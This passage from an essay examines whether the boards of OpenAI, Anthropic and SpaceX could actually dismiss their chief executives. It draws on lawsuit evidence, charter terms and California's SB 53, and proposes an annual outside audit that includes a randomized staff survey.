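Lawsuits can uncover evidence that no filing contains. In his memo, Sutskever had accused Altman, based on a secondhand account, of misreporting what the legal department thought about a safety review. Murati herself testified about this in Musk's lawsuit. When asked under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*). Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces an email that Microsoft's Kevin Scott sent to colleagues two days after the dismissal, in which he gave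 his account of the quarrel between Sutskever and Altman.

Testimony and messages like these are the best available evidence of how people behave when a board dismisses a chief executive. But they became public more than two years later, and only because a billionaire with a grievance was willing to pay for the case. Shareholder disputes at SpaceX can go to private arbitration, so similar evidence there might never become public.

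### How two hidden terms came to light

OpenAI's two-thirds rule became widely known on May 10, 2026, about seven months after the company adopted it. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), in the Shopifreaks newsletter, reported that David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, released court documents that day describing the new bylaw. Musk was suing over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, not over the vote needed to dismiss Altman. If he had settled in April, most people outside the company might still not know about the rule.

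Outsiders wanted to know who could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the majority of shareholders needed to do so would grow over time. The public debate lacked the figures until June 2024, when Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from Delaware and posted the relevant terms on AI Lab Watch (*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, 2024).

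The charter offered two ways to reach the required majority, and both became harder a year after the trust's powers had fully taken effect.

| | Before that date | From that date |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the first investors' shares and of other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the first investors' and 75% of the others |
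| One combined vote | 75% of all general votes | 85% of all general votes |

Three-quarters of the directors also had to agree to such a change, which means four on a five-member board. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support weakening the trust.

Stein-Perlman's careful work was inconclusive, partly because Stein-Perlman could not see the trust agreement, which might have contained an easier route, or tell who held which shares. One clause seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the trust at all while its special stock existed, though Stein-Perlman suspected this was a misreading.

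The charter also referred to documents that outsiders could not read. By March 2025, it allowed a private agreement with investors to list decisions that needed the approval of either the investors' own director or 61% of the directors in office. If dismissing the chief executive was on that list, the trust's three directors could not have done it alone, because three of five directors is only 60%. Anthropic's stock market listing presumably ended this arrangement, since outside investors no longer choose a director.

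Anthropic published the trust agreement in October 2026, 28 months after Stein-Perlman's post, and Financial Express could then list the founders' shareholdings from the revised prospectus. By then the founders and employees could together overrule the trust, so the thresholds outsiders had worked out no longer described who held that power. Someone has to repeat this kind of check whenever the company amends a document.

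Both companies could have spared outsiders the investigation by publishing their bylaws and every agreement that limits the board. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no technical secrets.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees may know about side deals that do not appear in any filing. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other requirements.

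Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, but no report goes to an officer accused in it. A safety researcher who thought the chief executive was hiding an alarming test result could therefore reach the directors without going through the chief executive.

SB 53 is less useful for exposing a secret deal that protects the chief executive's job. Such a deal is probably not a catastrophic danger in itself, and a finance manager who finds it may not be among the staff the law protects. At a listed company, that manager could tell the SEC that the company had left a material contract out of its filings. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

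SB 53 penalises large developers for false statements about whether they follow their published safety framework. A company could make the law more useful here by writing its dismissal rule and its chief executive's promise into that framework, because it could then face a penalty for misdescribing them. But according to Not For Private Gain, the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. The older one commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer one provides only that the company "may" ask for outside input.

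No US law requires an auditor to check whether a board could dismiss its chief executive. Financial auditors already do some of this work when they read board minutes and have managers sign a statement that they have disclosed any side agreements with related parties. But they are looking for things that affect the accounts. Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, according to thezvi. They would examine its models, not the board's powers, but the arrangement suggests that an AI company can give outsiders close access without losing control of its secrets.

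### A proposed annual check

The hardest thing to verify is how people would behave. One possible check, which is a proposal and not an existing practice at any leading AI company, would have an outside auditor do four things each year:

1. Collect signed statements from the chief executive, the directors, any controlling founders and the company's main partners that they know of no agreement, written or unwritten, that would obstruct a dismissal.
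2. Choose a date, at a day's notice, on which the chief executive gives up all access for two weeks and the named interim takes over. US bank regulators have long advised banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take two weeks off in a row, because fraud often surfaces when someone else does the work.
3. Survey the staff confidentially about what they would do if the board dismissed the chief executive.
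4. Publish a report on what worked, what failed and what the auditor could not check. It would also list each time the directors overruled the chief executive that year, and whether the chief executive complied.

The chief executive should have no part in choosing the auditor. The Foundation could appoint the auditor at OpenAI and the trust could at Anthropic, ideally for a single five-year term so that nobody could replace the auditor over a bad report. At SpaceX, Musk elects most of the directors, so it is hard to see who could make an independent choice.

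The survey can protect employees who might not trust a promise of confidentiality, even from the people running it. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers "yes, I would threaten to leave" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that person would really threaten to leave. If 65% answer yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the staff would threaten to leave. With 1,000 answers, that estimate is accurate to within about six percentage points.

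The biggest weakness of the check is staged compliance, in which people behave well because they know it is a test. In a rehearsal, everyone knows the chief executive will be back in two weeks, so nobody has a reason to resist. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test, but they polluted far more on the road.

A failed rehearsal is therefore more informative than a successful one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all companies would accept a real dismissal, and that 95% of those companies pass the rehearsal, as do 80% of the rest. Passing then raises the chance that a company would accept a real dismissal from 50% to only 54%, while failing lowers it to 20%.

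The list of decisions on which the chief executive was overruled is harder to fake, because the chief executive has to give something up to comply. The two model delays that Zico Kolter described in court are evidence of this kind.

Signed statements deter people who fear being caught in a lie, but they cover only agreements that already exist. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a company to take in OpenAI's staff. A statement signed the day before, denying that any such arrangement existed, might well have been true.

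Employees would answer the survey without knowing the board's reasons, their colleagues' intentions or what a competitor might offer them. Publishing the result could also change whether they would threaten to leave. If the auditor announced that 80% of the staff would do so, employees and the chief executive would learn that a revolt was likely to succeed. The auditor could give the figure only to the non-employee directors, but then outsiders would not see the number they most need.

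The rehearsal could also reveal to a chief executive who plans to resist exactly which controls the board has prepared. A company would probably have to agree to all this voluntarily, and the chief executives who most need checking are the least likely to allow it, though outsiders could at least learn something from a refusal.

### What outsiders can establish at each company

The table applies the three checks to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX as of early December 2026.

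| Claim | Evidence | Who can check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** two-thirds of the non-employee directors can dismiss the chief executive | Accounts of the bylaws from Musk's lawsuit | Directors, and shareholders with a proper purpose | The exact count, and the vote needed to repeal the rule |
| **OpenAI:** no other document stops the Foundation from replacing directors to get around that rule | The California memorandum | The Foundation's directors and, in part, the attorneys general | Unpublished contracts, and the terms of any future listing |
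| **OpenAI:** people would let a dismissal stand | The 2023 reversal points the other way, while two delayed models are mildly encouraging | Nobody fully, though a staff survey would help | What Altman, the staff and partners would do now |
| **Anthropic:** the trust can elect four of seven directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | The prospectus and charter | Anyone | Little about the rule itself |
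| **Anthropic:** nobody can lawfully take that power from the trust | The published agreements point the other way, since founders and employees can apparently overrule it together | Anyone able to read the agreements | Private understandings among the founders |
| **Anthropic:** people would let a dismissal stand | Amodei's statement that the trust could have him removed, which is not a promise | Nobody fully, though a staff survey would help | Whether the founders and early employees would side with him |
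| **SpaceX:** only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk | The prospectus | Anyone | Little about the rule itself |
| **SpaceX:** no other document gives the directors a way around him | The charter and bylaws | Anyone, for the published documents | Private agreements, and who would control his shares after him |
| **SpaceX:** Musk would accept removal if the directors asked for it | His remark to Tesla's investors that removal should be possible | Nobody, unless he makes a public commitment about his votes | Whether he would ever vote to remove himself |
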